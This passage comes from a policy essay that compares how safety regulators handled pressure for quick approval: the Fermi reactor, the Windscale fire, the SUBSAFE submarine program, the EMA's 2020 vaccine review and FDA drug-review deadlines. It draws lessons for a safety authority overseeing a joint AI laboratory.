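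The law therefore made the committee harder to override but gave it no veto. It is unclear how much harder. According to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *A Compilation of Reports of The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards 1957-1984* (1985), the committee wrote more than 1,000 reports in those years, including statements of approval, "often with caveats", for every plant in the country. Publication may have led companies to fix their designs before the committee reported. The committee may also have learned to express its doubts as caveats. The approvals alone don't distinguish between these explanations, and they leave out plants that companies abandoned during review.

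### Five years of building

The hearing the unions had requested ran from January to August 1957. Four members of the safeguards committee said under questioning that they stood by the letter, but added that research had advanced. Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate who advised the companies, testified that tests at low power would reveal an instability long before it became dangerous. Manson Benedict, one of the more cautious committee members, accepted the method but wanted to know what had caused the trouble in EBR-I before anyone tried the method near Detroit.

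The Commission made the unions' task harder. Before the hearing, Price wrote to the Commission's employees and consultants that a consultant who testified voluntarily might break the conflict-of-interest laws and face prosecution. The Commission later narrowed this warning, but no atomic expert volunteered to testify for the unions. During the hearing, the Commission also signed a contract to give the companies up to $4.45 million in research and other help. The Joint Committee refused to authorise the money and put $1.5 million into general breeder research instead.

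Construction continued throughout. The unions argued that a large investment would create "irresistible pressure" to let the reactor run. The Commission replied that the companies had knowingly taken the risk, so the idea of such pressure was absurd. The Commission confirmed the permit in 1959. A federal appeals court declared the permit illegal in June 1960 and ordered construction to stop within fifteen days, but the companies obtained a stay.

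On 12 June 1961 the Supreme Court ruled by seven votes to two that the law let the Commission wait until the operating licence to make a definitive finding on safety. Justice William O. Douglas dissented, writing that once companies have spent millions, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant". By then the companies had been building the plant for almost five years and expected it to cost about $43 million.

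The Court did not decide whether the reactor was safe. Archibald Cox, who argued the government's case, had told Anderson that the law gave judges no power to second-guess the Commission on such questions, so nobody else could correct the Commission if it made a bad mistake.

### From approval to accident

In October 1962 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards withdrew its objections. Its *Report on Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant (PRDC)* (1962) states that data from the intervening years had removed the reservations in its earlier letters. The data came from two new cores in EBR-I, a British fast reactor at Dounreay, and the Soviet BR-5 fast reactor. The United States had wanted to stay ahead of other countries in this technology, but data from Britain and the Soviet Union helped to show that its reactor could run safely.

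The committee approved operation only up to 1 megawatt of heat, half a percent of the 200 planned, which is how a conditional approval is supposed to work. But it had written in 1956 that only the EBR-II program could provide operating experience with a similar reactor in time, and EBR-II did not generate power until 1964. The committee therefore settled for less operating experience than it had asked for. Better theory and the small first step may have justified this, or Douglas may have been right about momentum. The letter does not discuss EBR-II's delay, so it is hard to tell which.

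On 5 October 1966, while the reactor was running well below full power, a piece of zirconium plate came loose at the bottom of the vessel and blocked the flow of sodium to part of the core. Two fuel assemblies partly melted. The operators shut the reactor down, and no dangerous amount of radioactivity escaped. Repairs took almost four years, and in 1972 the owners decided to close the plant for good.

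Engineers had added the plate late in construction to protect the vessel in case fuel melted. The committee's letter, which was mostly about unstable chain reactions, had not predicted anything like the accident. Brooks came closer in a separate note in 1956. He wrote that new reactors always produce surprises, often over "matters of apparently trivial detail", and that a prototype at a remote site was valuable mainly because it would reveal them. The accident supports his general point, but it does not prove that the Commission should have refused the permit, because the containment was never seriously tested and a prototype might not have had the same plate.

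### Windscale, 1957

During the Fermi hearing, Britain was pushing two older reactors beyond their design. The Windscale piles, on the coast of north-west England, were large blocks of graphite with channels for uranium fuel, and fans blew air through them for cooling. Engineers had built them to make plutonium for the first British atomic bombs.

The government then wanted a hydrogen bomb. Sun recounts that the American test of 1 March 1954 made the bomb more important to Britain, which needed its own to have any influence in Washington. Ministers also feared that an international ban on testing would come before Britain had finished. The new program required tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that the piles were not designed to make.

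There was no time to build a new reactor, so the staff adapted the old ones. They loaded cartridges containing lithium, which turns into tritium when neutrons strike it. The cartridges absorbed neutrons that the chain reaction needed, so the staff used richer uranium and trimmed the cooling fins on the fuel cans, whose aluminium also absorbed neutrons. The reactors could now make tritium, but they ran hotter and the fuel lost heat less easily. Today I Found Out's *The Windscale Nuclear Disaster*, a popular account, adds that hot areas formed where the temperature sensors could not detect them.

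By later accounts, technical staff at Windscale warned repeatedly that these changes were using up the safety margin, but they could not stop them by withholding a licence. The UK Atomic Energy Authority ran the piles, set their production targets and judged their safety, and no outside inspector had to agree. The risk seems to have grown through a series of changes that each looked manageable, rather than through a single decision to accept more of it. The first tritium run went well, which made the next change easier to defend.

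The fire began during a routine operation. Neutrons knock carbon atoms in graphite out of place, which stores energy that the graphite can later release as sudden heat. To prevent this, operators periodically warmed the pile so that the energy came out slowly. On 8 October 1957 they decided that the first heating of Pile No. 1 had not worked fully and heated it again. Two days later they found uranium burning in the core. They put the fire out with water on 11 October, after other methods had failed and despite the danger of an explosion. The authorities banned milk from about 200 square miles of farmland, and later estimates attribute roughly 100 to 240 cancers to the radioactive material released.

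One earlier warning did have an effect. During construction, the physicist John Cockcroft insisted on adding filters at the top of the piles' chimneys, an expensive late change that people called "Cockcroft's folly". According to the American Nuclear Society's *The legacy of Windscale Pile No. 1* (2025), the accident would have been far worse without them. Cockcroft was senior enough to force the change, and once the filters were in place, they needed no further approval from people under pressure to produce tritium.

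Sir William Penney, who was in charge of designing the British bomb, led the inquiry. His committee found that the second heating had come too soon and too fast, and had probably burst a fuel can. It criticised the instruments, the lack of proper written instructions and the division of responsibilities at the site. Later researchers suspected that a lithium cartridge might have caught fire first, which would connect the accident more directly to the hydrogen bomb program.

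The inquiry finished on 26 October 1957, but the public did not see its *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile* until January 1988. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan feared it would harm negotiations for nuclear cooperation with the United States. He instead released a government summary on 8 November, the same day Britain exploded its first successful hydrogen bomb, over the Pacific. In the United States, Anderson had obtained his letter within four months because one party could use it against another. In Britain, both main parties supported the bomb, and nobody outside the government had a comparable reason to fight for the report.

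### Thresher and the submarine safety program

The US Navy seems to be a counterexample, because it kept a strict safety rule through almost thirty years of competition with the Soviet Union.

The nuclear submarine *Thresher* sank during a deep dive off New England on 10 April 1963, killing all 129 people aboard. The Navy's inquiry concluded that a pipe had probably burst in the engine room and that the spray had shorted electrical equipment, which shut down the reactor. The crew would then have tried to surface by blowing air into the ballast tanks, but moisture in the air lines probably froze and blocked the flow.

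Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told Congress in 2003 that *Thresher* had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last refit, the shipyard tested 145 of them with ultrasound, on the understanding that the testing would not delay the ship. Fourteen percent of the tested joints fell below standard. If the other joints failed at the same rate, more than 400 were defective when *Thresher* sailed.

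The Navy set up its submarine safety program, SUBSAFE, in December 1963. The program covers only the parts that keep the sea out of a submarine and those that bring the submarine back to the surface after flooding. The shipyard must hold "objective quality evidence" for each of these parts, which is a record of a measurement, test or observation that someone else can check. An experienced welder's word that a joint is sound does not count. Auditors compare the records with the submarine before the Navy certifies it to dive to its full depth. A later repair that opens a certified system needs new evidence.

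The manager responsible for a submarine's cost and schedule cannot waive a requirement alone and may choose only among options that a separate technical authority has accepted. This protects especially against approvals based on less evidence, because a missing record is easy to notice and somebody has to sign for it.

By Sullivan's count, the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years. It has not lost a certified submarine since. The program's record is good, but these commonly used figures overstate the improvement. Many of the 16 were primitive early boats, and between the end of the Second World War and 1963 the Navy lost three: *Cochino* after battery explosions, *Stickleback* in a collision, and *Thresher*. The program was designed to prevent only the kind of accident that sank *Thresher*.

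### Scorpion's missing safety work

The submarine *Scorpion* sank near the Azores in May 1968 with 99 men aboard. It was not certified, because the Navy had deferred part of its safety work.

A full safety overhaul kept a submarine in the shipyard for a long time, and the Navy wanted its submarines at sea tracking Soviet ones. In 1966 Admiral David McDonald, the Chief of Naval Operations, approved a shortened overhaul for *Scorpion* and then let the yard postpone the remaining safety changes, including improvements to the emergency surfacing system. In the meantime the Navy limited *Scorpion* to a depth of about 500 feet instead of its normal 700.

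Nobody knows whether the missing work mattered, because the Navy's court of inquiry could not establish the cause of the loss. Later theories include a torpedo accident and a battery explosion. Sullivan told Congress that certification would probably not have prevented the loss. If the trouble began with flooding, though, a better emergency system might have given the crew a chance of surviving.

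Either way, the case should change how we read the program's record. When operations and certification conflicted, the head of the Navy left the standard unchanged but sent an uncertified submarine to sea. *Scorpion*'s loss did not count as a failure of the program because the submarine had never completed certification. A joint laboratory could keep a similarly perfect record by running its most urgent models under temporary exemptions.

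### Why certification lasted

| Question | Fermi, 1956 | Windscale, 1957 | Submarines after 1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Were the principals unanimous? | On speed, nearly; on public or private ownership, no | Apparently | On keeping the program, apparently yes |
| Was a rival the reason? | Partly; private industry also had to prove itself | Partly; a test ban and American cooperation mattered too | For *Scorpion*, largely |
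| What was relaxed? | The evidence, which the companies could supply later | The margin of safety in the fuel and core | *Scorpion*'s safety work, in return for a depth limit |
| What did the law require? | A finding by the Commission; its advisers could not refuse | No outside approval | The Navy's own rule, which its chief could set aside |
| Who broke ranks? | Murray, then Anderson and the unions | Technical staff, inside the organisation | No senior officer in public over *Scorpion* |

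The submarine program had no more legal protection than the others, since the Navy wrote the rule and could have abolished it. But the fleet can't use a sunken submarine any more than one held in the yard, so an admiral worried about the Soviet Union had a military reason to want sound pipes. The danger also fell on the Navy's own people. The seventeen civilians who died on *Thresher* included shipyard employees who had come along for the trials. By contrast, the risk the Commission accepted at Lagoona Beach fell mostly on people in Michigan and Ohio who had no part in the decision.

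The depth limit also helped, because it let the Navy send an uncertified submarine to sea without pretending that it was safe at full depth. Commanders got much of what they wanted, and the rule stayed in force. This resembles Lohmann's argument that a rule is more likely to survive if people know in advance how it can be relaxed. The safeguards committee similarly approved running the Fermi reactor at half a percent of its full power. An AI safety authority could also approve a model for a few internal users while tests continue, provided the model is no more dangerous to them or anyone else than a shallow dive was to *Scorpion*'s crew.

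SUBSAFE may also have faced less pressure than one would expect of a Cold War program. The Soviet Union had more submarines, but for most of the Cold War the American ones were quieter and better, so the U.S. Navy could keep submarines in the shipyard for some time without losing its lead. The Soviet Navy, which was trying to catch up, lost at least three nuclear submarines at sea between 1970 and 1989. Fires or explosions started those accidents, though, so a program like SUBSAFE might not have prevented them.

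## A multinational regulator under pressure: the European Medicines Agency in 2020

The safety bodies at Lagoona Beach, Windscale and Port Chicago each answered to one government. The European Medicines Agency serves all 27 states of the European Union (EU), plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. That makes it the closest match for the safety authority of a joint laboratory. In late 2020 it was reviewing the Covid-19 vaccine from the German company BioNTech and its American partner Pfizer. Britain authorised the vaccine on 2 December and the United States on 11 December. European governments then pressed the agency to hurry, and it brought its decision forward by eight days.

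The vaccine did not prove unsafe. The case is useful because it left an unusually full record of how a multinational authority behaves when nearly everyone it answers to wants the same approval.

The comparison with an AI laboratory is weaker for the rival. A rival AI program might endanger the laboratory's members, but British vaccinations did Europeans no harm. The danger came from the disease, which the vaccine protected against. Foreign approvals mattered mainly because they made European governments look slow.

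### How the EU approves a vaccine

The agency's committee for human medicines, which includes representatives of every member state, evaluates a company's data and gives an opinion. The European Commission, the EU's executive, then checks the file, consults the member states and decides whether to authorise the medicine (European Commission, 2020).

In 2020 the Commission was also the vaccine's customer. It had ordered 200 million doses, with another 100 million to come, and had promised that every member state would get the vaccine at the same time. The management of a joint laboratory would have a similar double role, since it would pay for a model and then want permission to use it.

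The agency used a conditional marketing authorisation, which EU law allows on less complete data than usual. The European Medicines Agency's *Assessment report Comirnaty* (2021), on the vaccine sold under that name, sets out the four conditions: the benefits must outweigh the risks, the company must be likely to supply the missing data, the medicine must meet an unmet need, and the benefit of having it immediately must outweigh the risk of what is still unknown. Britain and the United States instead allowed temporary emergency use of an unlicensed product.

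To save time, the agency began reading data before the companies applied. It started reviewing the laboratory and animal studies on 6 October and the manufacturing data on 7 November, and received the formal application on 30 November. Starting early is a less worrying way to shorten a review than examining less.

### The emails of November

On 19 November, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, told reporters that the Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna vaccines could be authorised in the second half of December if everything went smoothly (Euronews, 2020). She attributed this timetable to the agency (The Journal, 2020).

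The public learned what the agency's staff thought about this pressure only because hackers broke into its systems. In January 2021, almost 900 pages of emails and documents appeared on two hacker forums. *The European Medicines Agency's COVID-19 Vaccine Leaks* (Patnaik and Hordijk, 2021) describes an email of 19 November in which an agency official told a colleague about a call with a European commissioner. The atmosphere had been "rather tense", and the official took this as a hint of what the agency could expect if it did not meet the Commission's hopes, realistic or not. The Commission would not accept a delay of several weeks after the British and American approvals. According to NL Times' *EMA pressured to approve first Covid vaccine quickly*, the agency's deputy director, Noel Wathion, warned that day about the "political fallout" of a late approval.

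The official who described the call expected a storm and asked, "Whose support can we then rely on?" A safety authority faces the same question when every member wants faster approvals. The next day, another email noted that von der Leyen had named two vaccines, both of which still had unresolved issues. On 22 November, an official told Commission staff that the agency was speeding everything up as much as possible but had to keep its review robust.

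The European Medicines Agency's *Cyberattack on EMA* announced on 15 January 2021 that the hackers had manipulated some of the stolen correspondence in a way that could undermine trust in vaccines. Ten days later, another update under the same title confirmed that individual emails were authentic, though the hackers had selected and combined material from different users and added their own titles. The agency also acknowledged to Patnaik and Hordijk that the emails reflected real discussions. The quotations are therefore probably genuine, but hackers who wanted to discredit the agency would have had little reason to publish its calmer exchanges.

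Both the agency and the Commission denied that politics had influenced the review. The emails are consistent with those denials, because an agency can come under pressure without giving way. They are good evidence that the Commission pressed the agency, but much weaker evidence about how the pressure affected the review.

### Broken strands of mRNA

The main unresolved issue with the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine concerned manufacturing. The vaccine contains messenger RNA (mRNA), a long molecule with instructions for making the coronavirus's spike protein. Cells make the protein, and the immune system learns to recognise it. If an mRNA strand breaks, a cell may make a shortened protein or none.

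The companies had made the doses for their main trial with one process and planned to make commercial doses with another, which worked on a larger scale and purified the mRNA differently. Patnaik and Hordijk report that 69 to 81 percent of the mRNA in the trial batches was intact. In early commercial batches the average was about 59 percent, and some had only 51 percent. *The EMA covid-19 data leak* (2021), an investigation in the medical journal BMJ, quotes an email that described a drop from about 78 to 55 percent.

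A dose with fewer intact strands might protect people less well, and the fragments might lead cells to make unintended proteins that provoked an immune reaction. The agency raised the difference between the batches with the companies as a "major objection". On 23 November an official wrote that it was hard to predict whether laboratory data would be enough or the companies would need more clinical data. New clinical studies would almost certainly have ruled out approval in December.

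According to another email two days later, the latest batches were back to around 70 to 75 percent. Health Canada, which was reviewing the same vaccine, later told the BMJ that Pfizer had investigated the cause and changed its process to bring the commercial batches into line with those in the trials. The European committee also made the companies tighten their limits for the finished product.

Some fragments remained. The committee said in its public report that it considered the risk low because the dose was only 30 micrograms, the trial vaccine had also contained fragments without causing major safety concerns, and any one kind of fragment would be far rarer than the intact strand. Steve Pascolo, an mRNA researcher in Zurich, told Patnaik and Hordijk that he saw no serious problem with safety or efficacy. He said a single microgram had been enough to produce an immune response in BioNTech's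 early trials.

The committee still wanted more data on the fragments and gave the companies until July 2021 to supply it. The companies submitted it on 2 August. The European Medicines Agency's *Assessment report on the annual renewal of the conditional marketing authorisation* listed the obligation as "not fulfilled", which may only mean that reviewers had not finished assessing the data.

Outsiders cannot fully check how strict the agency was. The BMJ asked regulators and manufacturers what percentage of intact mRNA they would accept, and none gave a figure, which the regulators considered commercially confidential. The technology was also so new that there was no customary limit for comparison. The agency may have chosen the same limit it would have in a calmer year, but the public cannot confirm this.

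### From 29 December to 21 December

On 10 December the agency's executive director, Emer Cooke, told a committee of the European Parliament that a decision would come by 29 December. The Journal's *EU medicines regulator says data 'looks robust'* reports that she would not guarantee approval, because the agency still had issues to resolve.

By then European governments were losing patience. When Britain authorised the vaccine, the German health minister, Jens Spahn, had defended the EU's slower procedure. But infections in Germany were soaring, and people abroad were already receiving a vaccine that a German company had developed. Applied Clinical Trials' *COVID Vaccines' Collateral Damage to EU* (2020) reports that Spahn began to complain publicly about the delay and that politicians across Europe followed within days.

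On 15 December the agency moved the committee's meeting from 29 to 21 December. *EU regulators move up Pfizer vaccine assessment to Dec. 21* (Grieshaber and Jordans, 2020) says Spahn told reporters that day that he had direct confirmation of approval by 23 December. By 16 December several health ministers had announced that vaccinations would begin on the 27th. The committee had not yet voted, but a refusal would now have embarrassed half a dozen governments.

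The committee recommended the vaccine unanimously on 21 December. The Commission had been expected to take two or three days to decide, but authorised the vaccine within hours (Furtula and Jordans, 2020, *EU greenlights COVID-19 vaccine after agency gives safety OK*).

The European Medicines Agency's *Update on assessment of the BioNTech and Pfizer BNT162b2 vaccine* (2020) attributed the new date to data that the committee had requested and the companies had sent on the evening of 14 December. The agency kept the 29 December meeting in reserve in case the committee needed more time. Cooke later added that staff had found more work they could do in parallel, and that the data had been more convincing than they expected.

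The new data and the pressure may both have influenced the agency's decision to change the date. The data arrived the evening before the announcement, which supports the agency's account. But Spahn had been complaining for days, and the staff had been worrying about a late approval since November. A less anxious agency might have kept its original date even with the same data.

### What moved and what held

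The date clearly moved. The agency also brought forward its decision on the Moderna vaccine, from 12 January to 6 January.

The agency kept to the conditional route and its four conditions, although the German Hospital Association had called for an emergency authorisation so that mobile teams could reach nursing homes before Christmas. The agency's approval came 19 days after Britain's, even though the official had warned in a November email that the Commission would not tolerate a gap of several weeks.

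The committee also refused to let the companies state in the instructions that each vial could provide up to six doses instead of five. The change would have been very popular because it would have yielded 20 percent more doses from the same supply, but the companies had sent no data showing that staff could reliably extract a sixth dose. The committee told them to apply again with evidence.

The committee was more flexible about where the companies tested their batches. It let them do some of the testing in United States laboratories until 31 August 2021, when testing had to move to the EU. Unlike Roosevelt's suspension of the load lines, this exception had an end date.

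The agency used two of the four forms of relaxation: it shortened its review and accepted some evidence later than usual, under a legal route that already allowed this. There is no sign that it lowered its standard, but this is hard to confirm because the limits are confidential. A single vaccine cannot show whether hurried reviews are worse on average; statistics on many drug approvals are a better guide.

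Approving the vaccine later than other countries also had an advantage. By 21 December the committee knew of three severe allergic reactions among people vaccinated in other countries, and it considered them in its advice on giving the vaccine. The American reactor at Lagoona Beach had also benefited from British and Soviet experience. A joint laboratory could learn from a rival's model in the same way, as long as the rival's mistakes did not harm everyone.

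### How unanimous were the states?

On 16 December, officials from the member states discussed the vaccines by video conference. The *Presidency summary of the video conference at deputy-level on Covid-19 vaccines* (German Presidency of the Council of the EU, 2020) records that all of them wanted access to safe and effective vaccines as quickly as possible. A large majority were ready to start vaccinating immediately, and none mentioned a major obstacle.

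Governments were close to unanimous in wanting a faster approval, but nobody in the summary asked for a lower standard. Italy's health minister hoped for an earlier approval "in compliance with all safety procedures". Governments also needed people to accept the vaccine, so they had a reason to want a review that looked thorough. Members of a joint AI laboratory may not have that reason, because a model can be useful to them even if the public distrusts it.

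The few public objections came from people who did not speak for a government. *EU set to approve COVID vaccine by Christmas* (Wesel, 2020) quotes Peter Liese, a member of the European Parliament, who argued that careful testing would help answer sceptics and that a few weeks would make little difference to the pandemic by spring. Yannis Natsis, whose organisation had a seat on the agency's board, warned politicians to be careful about the expectations they raised, but neither he nor Liese could have delayed the vote.

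The committee's chair, Harald Enzmann, argues in Scrip's *Pfizer/BioNTech COVID-19 Vaccine Wins EU Green Light* (2020) that having a representative from every state leaves almost no opportunity for pressure from "one or the other corner". Chatham House made much the same case for CERN's constitution. The argument is a good one against a single overbearing state, but in December 2020 the pressure was coming from most states at once.

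Enzmann also had a better argument. Every state was so interested in this vaccine that each could find people to help with the assessment, and he thought too many were involved for anyone to whitewash the result. This protection works even when governments agree, as long as some reviewers would refuse to keep quiet about a serious flaw. A joint laboratory could copy it by borrowing reviewers from many national institutes. These reviewers would have jobs to return to if they made themselves unpopular.

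The governments' demands combined persuasion and pressure. Germany reported 500 more deaths on the day the agency moved its meeting, and those deaths were a good reason to work over Christmas, regardless of who raised them. The prospect of political fallout for the Commission was only pressure, because it had no bearing on whether the vaccine was safe.

### Leaving instead of overriding

Member states could bypass the agency without overruling it, because an EU directive allows each of them to permit the temporary use of an unauthorised medicine in an emergency. Patnaik and Hordijk report that the Commission wanted to avoid a rush of national permits, which would have broken its promise that everyone would start together. The possibility that states would act alone therefore gave the Commission another reason to hurry the agency, even if no state explicitly threatened to do so.

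In the five-member example, the members' ideal limits after the rival gains ground are 5, 6, 7, 8 and 10 percent. If an override needs all five votes and carries a penalty of 3 units for each member, the authority can hold the limit at 2 percent, because the most cautious member would gain nothing by overriding it. Now suppose that any member can leave and set its own limit, with the same penalty. At 2 percent, everyone except the most cautious member would do better by leaving. The authority would have to raise the limit to 7 percent to keep the most impatient member, and the other four would stay at that limit too.

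The authority could also let that member go. With a limit of 5, it would lose only the member whose ideal is 10.

Hungary took the national route in January 2021, after the EU had approved its first vaccines. Its government complained that vaccination in the EU was "exceptionally slow", according to Medical Xpress' *Hungary first EU member to license Russian virus jab* (2021). On 21 January the Hungarian regulator, OGYÉI, issued temporary permits for the AstraZeneca vaccine and Russia's Sputnik V, neither of which had EU approval yet. OGYÉI (2021) said it had evaluated Sputnik V for more than two months and visited production sites, and that a state laboratory would test every batch. It relied on the British review for the AstraZeneca vaccine.

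A week later the government removed most of the regulator's discretion. DLA Piper's *Hungarian government legislative act opens the door to Chinese vaccines* (2021) explains that a decree published on 28 January covered vaccines already in use in three countries, including at least one EU member or candidate, and given to at least a million people. If the government requested a permit for such a vaccine, the regulator had to issue it without further investigation. The next day the regulator approved the Chinese company Sinopharm's vaccine. Hungary ordered five million doses, enough for about a quarter of its population, according to Medical Xpress' *Hungary first in EU to approve Chinese Covid vaccine* (2021).

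The decree shows how little a national regulator can do when one government controls the rules, because no one else could veto the change. Hungary could not change the European agency's rules alone, so those stayed the same. The decree does not show that the Sinopharm vaccine was unsafe.

The exit may even have protected the agency. Hungary got the vaccines it wanted without asking the other 26 states to accept a different standard, so it had less reason to attack the existing one. Lohmann's override procedure works in a similar way. But a Hungarian permit applied only in Hungary, while a state that left a joint laboratory to train a dangerous model could put its former partners at risk. The state might also take its data centres with it, unless a treaty made leaving slow or expensive.

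### The American guidance on two months of follow-up

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had faced pressure over the same vaccines that autumn. In September 2020 it drafted guidance asking companies seeking an emergency authorisation to follow trial participants for a median of at least two months after the last dose. This would almost certainly rule out authorising a vaccine before the presidential election on 3 November.

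On 23 September the White House chief of staff, Mark Meadows, told the FDA's commissioner, Stephen Hahn, to drop the guidance, according to officials quoted in *How the F.D.A. Stood Up to the President* (Kaplan, LaFraniere and colleagues, 2020). The House of Representatives' Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis later found that the White House had blocked the document for weeks. FDA scientists put a summary of the guidance in the appendix to briefing papers for outside advisers. They posted the papers on 6 October after giving the White House about an hour's notice, and the White House cleared the full guidance the same day.

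The guidance had no legal force (Roll Call, *FDA releases high coronavirus vaccine standards despite White House resistance*, 2020). It was also slightly flexible. Peter Marks, the FDA's head of vaccines, said a median of seven weeks would not be a problem (Mezher, *FDA issues COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance after clash with White House*, 2020).

The FDA held firm partly because it had industry support. Executives at Johnson & Johnson and Merck, which were both developing vaccines, called for the guidance to be released, and the biotechnology industry's trade association published a letter asking for it. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard professor, told Kaplan and colleagues that few people in industry wanted to seem to be pushing a product "on the president's timeline". A company that expects to sell millions of doses benefits commercially when people trust the regulator.

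The table puts the five questions to the three regulators.

| Question | European agency, December 2020 | Hungarian regulator, January 2021 | FDA, October 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Were the principals unanimous? | Nearly, on speed; nobody is on record asking for a lower standard | Yes; there was one government | The White House and health department objected, but vaccine makers backed the FDA |
| Was a rival the reason? | Partly; earlier approvals abroad embarrassed governments, but the disease was the danger | No; the government wanted vaccines sooner | No; an election was near |
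| What was relaxed? | The review time, and the date for some of the evidence | For Sinopharm, the regulator's own investigation | Almost nothing |
| What did the law require? | A committee opinion and a Commission decision, but states could issue national permits | After 28 January, a permit if the government asked | Little; the guidance was not binding |
| Who broke ranks? | No government; Liese and Natsis objected | Nobody on record | FDA scientists, with Hahn's support |

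The FDA's legal position cannot explain its success, because the agency had given way earlier that year under the same laws. It authorised the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine for Covid-19 patients despite a lack of evidence, and revoked the authorisation in June. By October, overriding the agency had become politically riskier. Hahn had publicly corrected a serious exaggeration about another treatment, eight senior FDA officials had warned in a newspaper against political interference, and dismissing Hahn just before an election would have looked bad.

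A joint laboratory would find it harder to recruit allies like the vaccine makers, which were outside the government and could contradict some White House officials' private claims that industry opposed the guidance. In a joint laboratory, the developer is the management, which wants the approval. The nearest equivalent may be outside customers, such as hospitals or banks, that would lose money by relying on a model nobody had properly tested.

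## Approval deadlines: drug statistics and the US nuclear regulator

Politicians who want faster approvals can write a deadline into law instead of phoning the safety authority as a European commissioner did in November 2020. A deadline is easy to defend because the safety standard stays the same on paper and the authority only has to decide sooner. It also covers every application, including those that nobody powerful cares about, which makes its effects easier to study. The United States, for example, has reviewed hundreds of drugs under deadlines since 1992.

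### A clock for new drugs

For two decades before 1992, the FDA had no time limit for reviewing a new drug, and critics complained that it was too slow. Congress responded with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, which charged drug companies fees so that the agency could hire reviewers and meet deadlines. The agency had six months to review a "priority" drug, one that improved significantly on existing treatments, and twelve months to review any other. In 1997 Congress cut the twelve-month deadline to ten months.

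The agency had to meet the deadline for nine in ten drugs or risk losing tens of millions of dollars for staff. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) points out that everyone can see a missed deadline immediately, while a bad approval may take years to come to light. It also notes that the agency has much less reason to hurry once a drug has missed its deadline.

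Carpenter and colleagues examined 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008 to see whether the deadline changed the agency's behaviour. They estimated the chance that a drug still under review would be approved in a given month. For priority drugs with a six-month limit, that chance was eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, and it fell almost twelvefold by the eighth. Before the law, approval had been less likely in the sixth month than in the fourth or the eighth. When the limit for standard drugs went from twelve months to ten, the peak in approvals moved too. This pattern is hard to explain by anything other than the deadline.

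### Safety problems after last-minute approvals

In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn compared the safety of drugs that the FDA approved shortly before a deadline with that of drugs it approved at other times under the same law. They counted a drug as having a serious problem if it later left the market for safety reasons or received a new black-box warning, the strongest warning on an American drug label.

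The FDA found mistakes in the data, and Carpenter published corrected figures that July. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives both versions.

| Share of drugs with a serious safety problem | Approved near the deadline | Approved at other times |
|---|---|---|
| As first published | 14% | 3% |
| After correction | 15% of 88 drugs | 5% of 226 drugs |

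Carpenter admitted leaving out "four or five" black-box warnings, but said many more were missing from the agency's own records. He released his raw data with a 151-page memo.

After the correction, drugs approved near the deadline still had a higher rate of problems, but the ratio between the two groups fell from almost five to three. The corrected percentages correspond to about 13 drugs with problems among those approved near the deadline and 11 among those approved at other times. At the lower rate, about 4 of the 88 drugs approved near the deadline would have had problems, so the difference comes from about nine drugs. A few disputed warnings could therefore change the result substantially.

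The 2012 study covers 337 drugs and counts an approval as last-minute if it came in the deadline month or the month before. It adjusts for the disease, the year, priority status, the company's experience and the number of earlier drugs for the same condition. The odds of a new black-box warning were 3.3 times as high for last-minute approvals, and the odds of a safety withdrawal 6.9 times as high. Both estimates are imprecise. The published standard errors imply 95 percent confidence intervals of about 1.2 to 8.7 for warnings and 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals.

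Another obvious explanation is that a drug with ambiguous trial results might keep reviewers busy until the deadline and later prove dangerous, even if the deadline did no harm. Carpenter and colleagues tried to account for this by matching drugs approved just before the deadline with similar drugs. One comparison used drugs approved at a similar point in the review before the law set a deadline, and the results agreed with their main finding. But matching can't account for a reviewer's private doubts about a drug, because it uses only recorded characteristics.

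### What reviewers do in the final weeks

A drug approval includes decisions about the dose, who may take the drug and the warnings on its label. The FDA often settles these near the end of a review, when it also consults its outside advisory committees. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff worried that deadlines made them rush the labels and left too little time for advisers.

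Carpenter and colleagues found some support for these concerns. Drugs reviewed under the deadlines were significantly less likely to go before an advisory committee than earlier drugs. Last-minute drugs seemed even less likely to do so, but that difference was significant in only one of two statistical models.

Losing the advisers may also weaken the agency politically. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of the research, finds that the FDA usually follows its committees and is usually more cautious than they are when it disagrees with them. Some researchers think the committees give the agency political cover for controversial decisions. An authority that skips its advisers to save time may therefore lack that cover when it wants to refuse an approval.

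An AI laboratory's equivalent of a drug label would be the conditions attached to a release, such as who may use the model, which tools it can control and how staff will monitor it. Even if a deadline left the standard for approval unchanged, it could give reviewers too little time to work out those conditions.

### Studies that found no effect

FDA researchers using the agency's internal database reached a different conclusion. Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, studied 219 drugs submitted from November 1997 onward and launched before the end of 2009. By July 2016, 11 had left the market for safety reasons and 30 had received new boxed warnings. Neither outcome was associated with when in the review period the FDA approved the drug.

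Their sample leaves out the first years under the law's deadlines, and 11 withdrawals are too few to rule out a moderate effect. One of the researchers, the FDA economist Clark Nardinelli, had written the agency's published reply to the 2008 study, so both sides had already taken positions on the question. But Schick and colleagues also suggest that reviewers could not have seen most of these dangers in the data they had, and a safety authority should take that explanation seriously. If it is right, another month with the same data would not have helped.

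Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, in *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, compared drugs approved before and after the 1992 law and found no significant difference in the rate of black-box warnings. This is compatible with Carpenter's result. Suppose 8 percent of drugs had serious problems before the law. Afterwards, extra reviewers might cut the rate to 6 percent for two thirds of drugs, while haste raised it to 12 percent for the third approved at the last minute. The average would still be 8 percent, even though last-minute approvals were twice as risky as the others.

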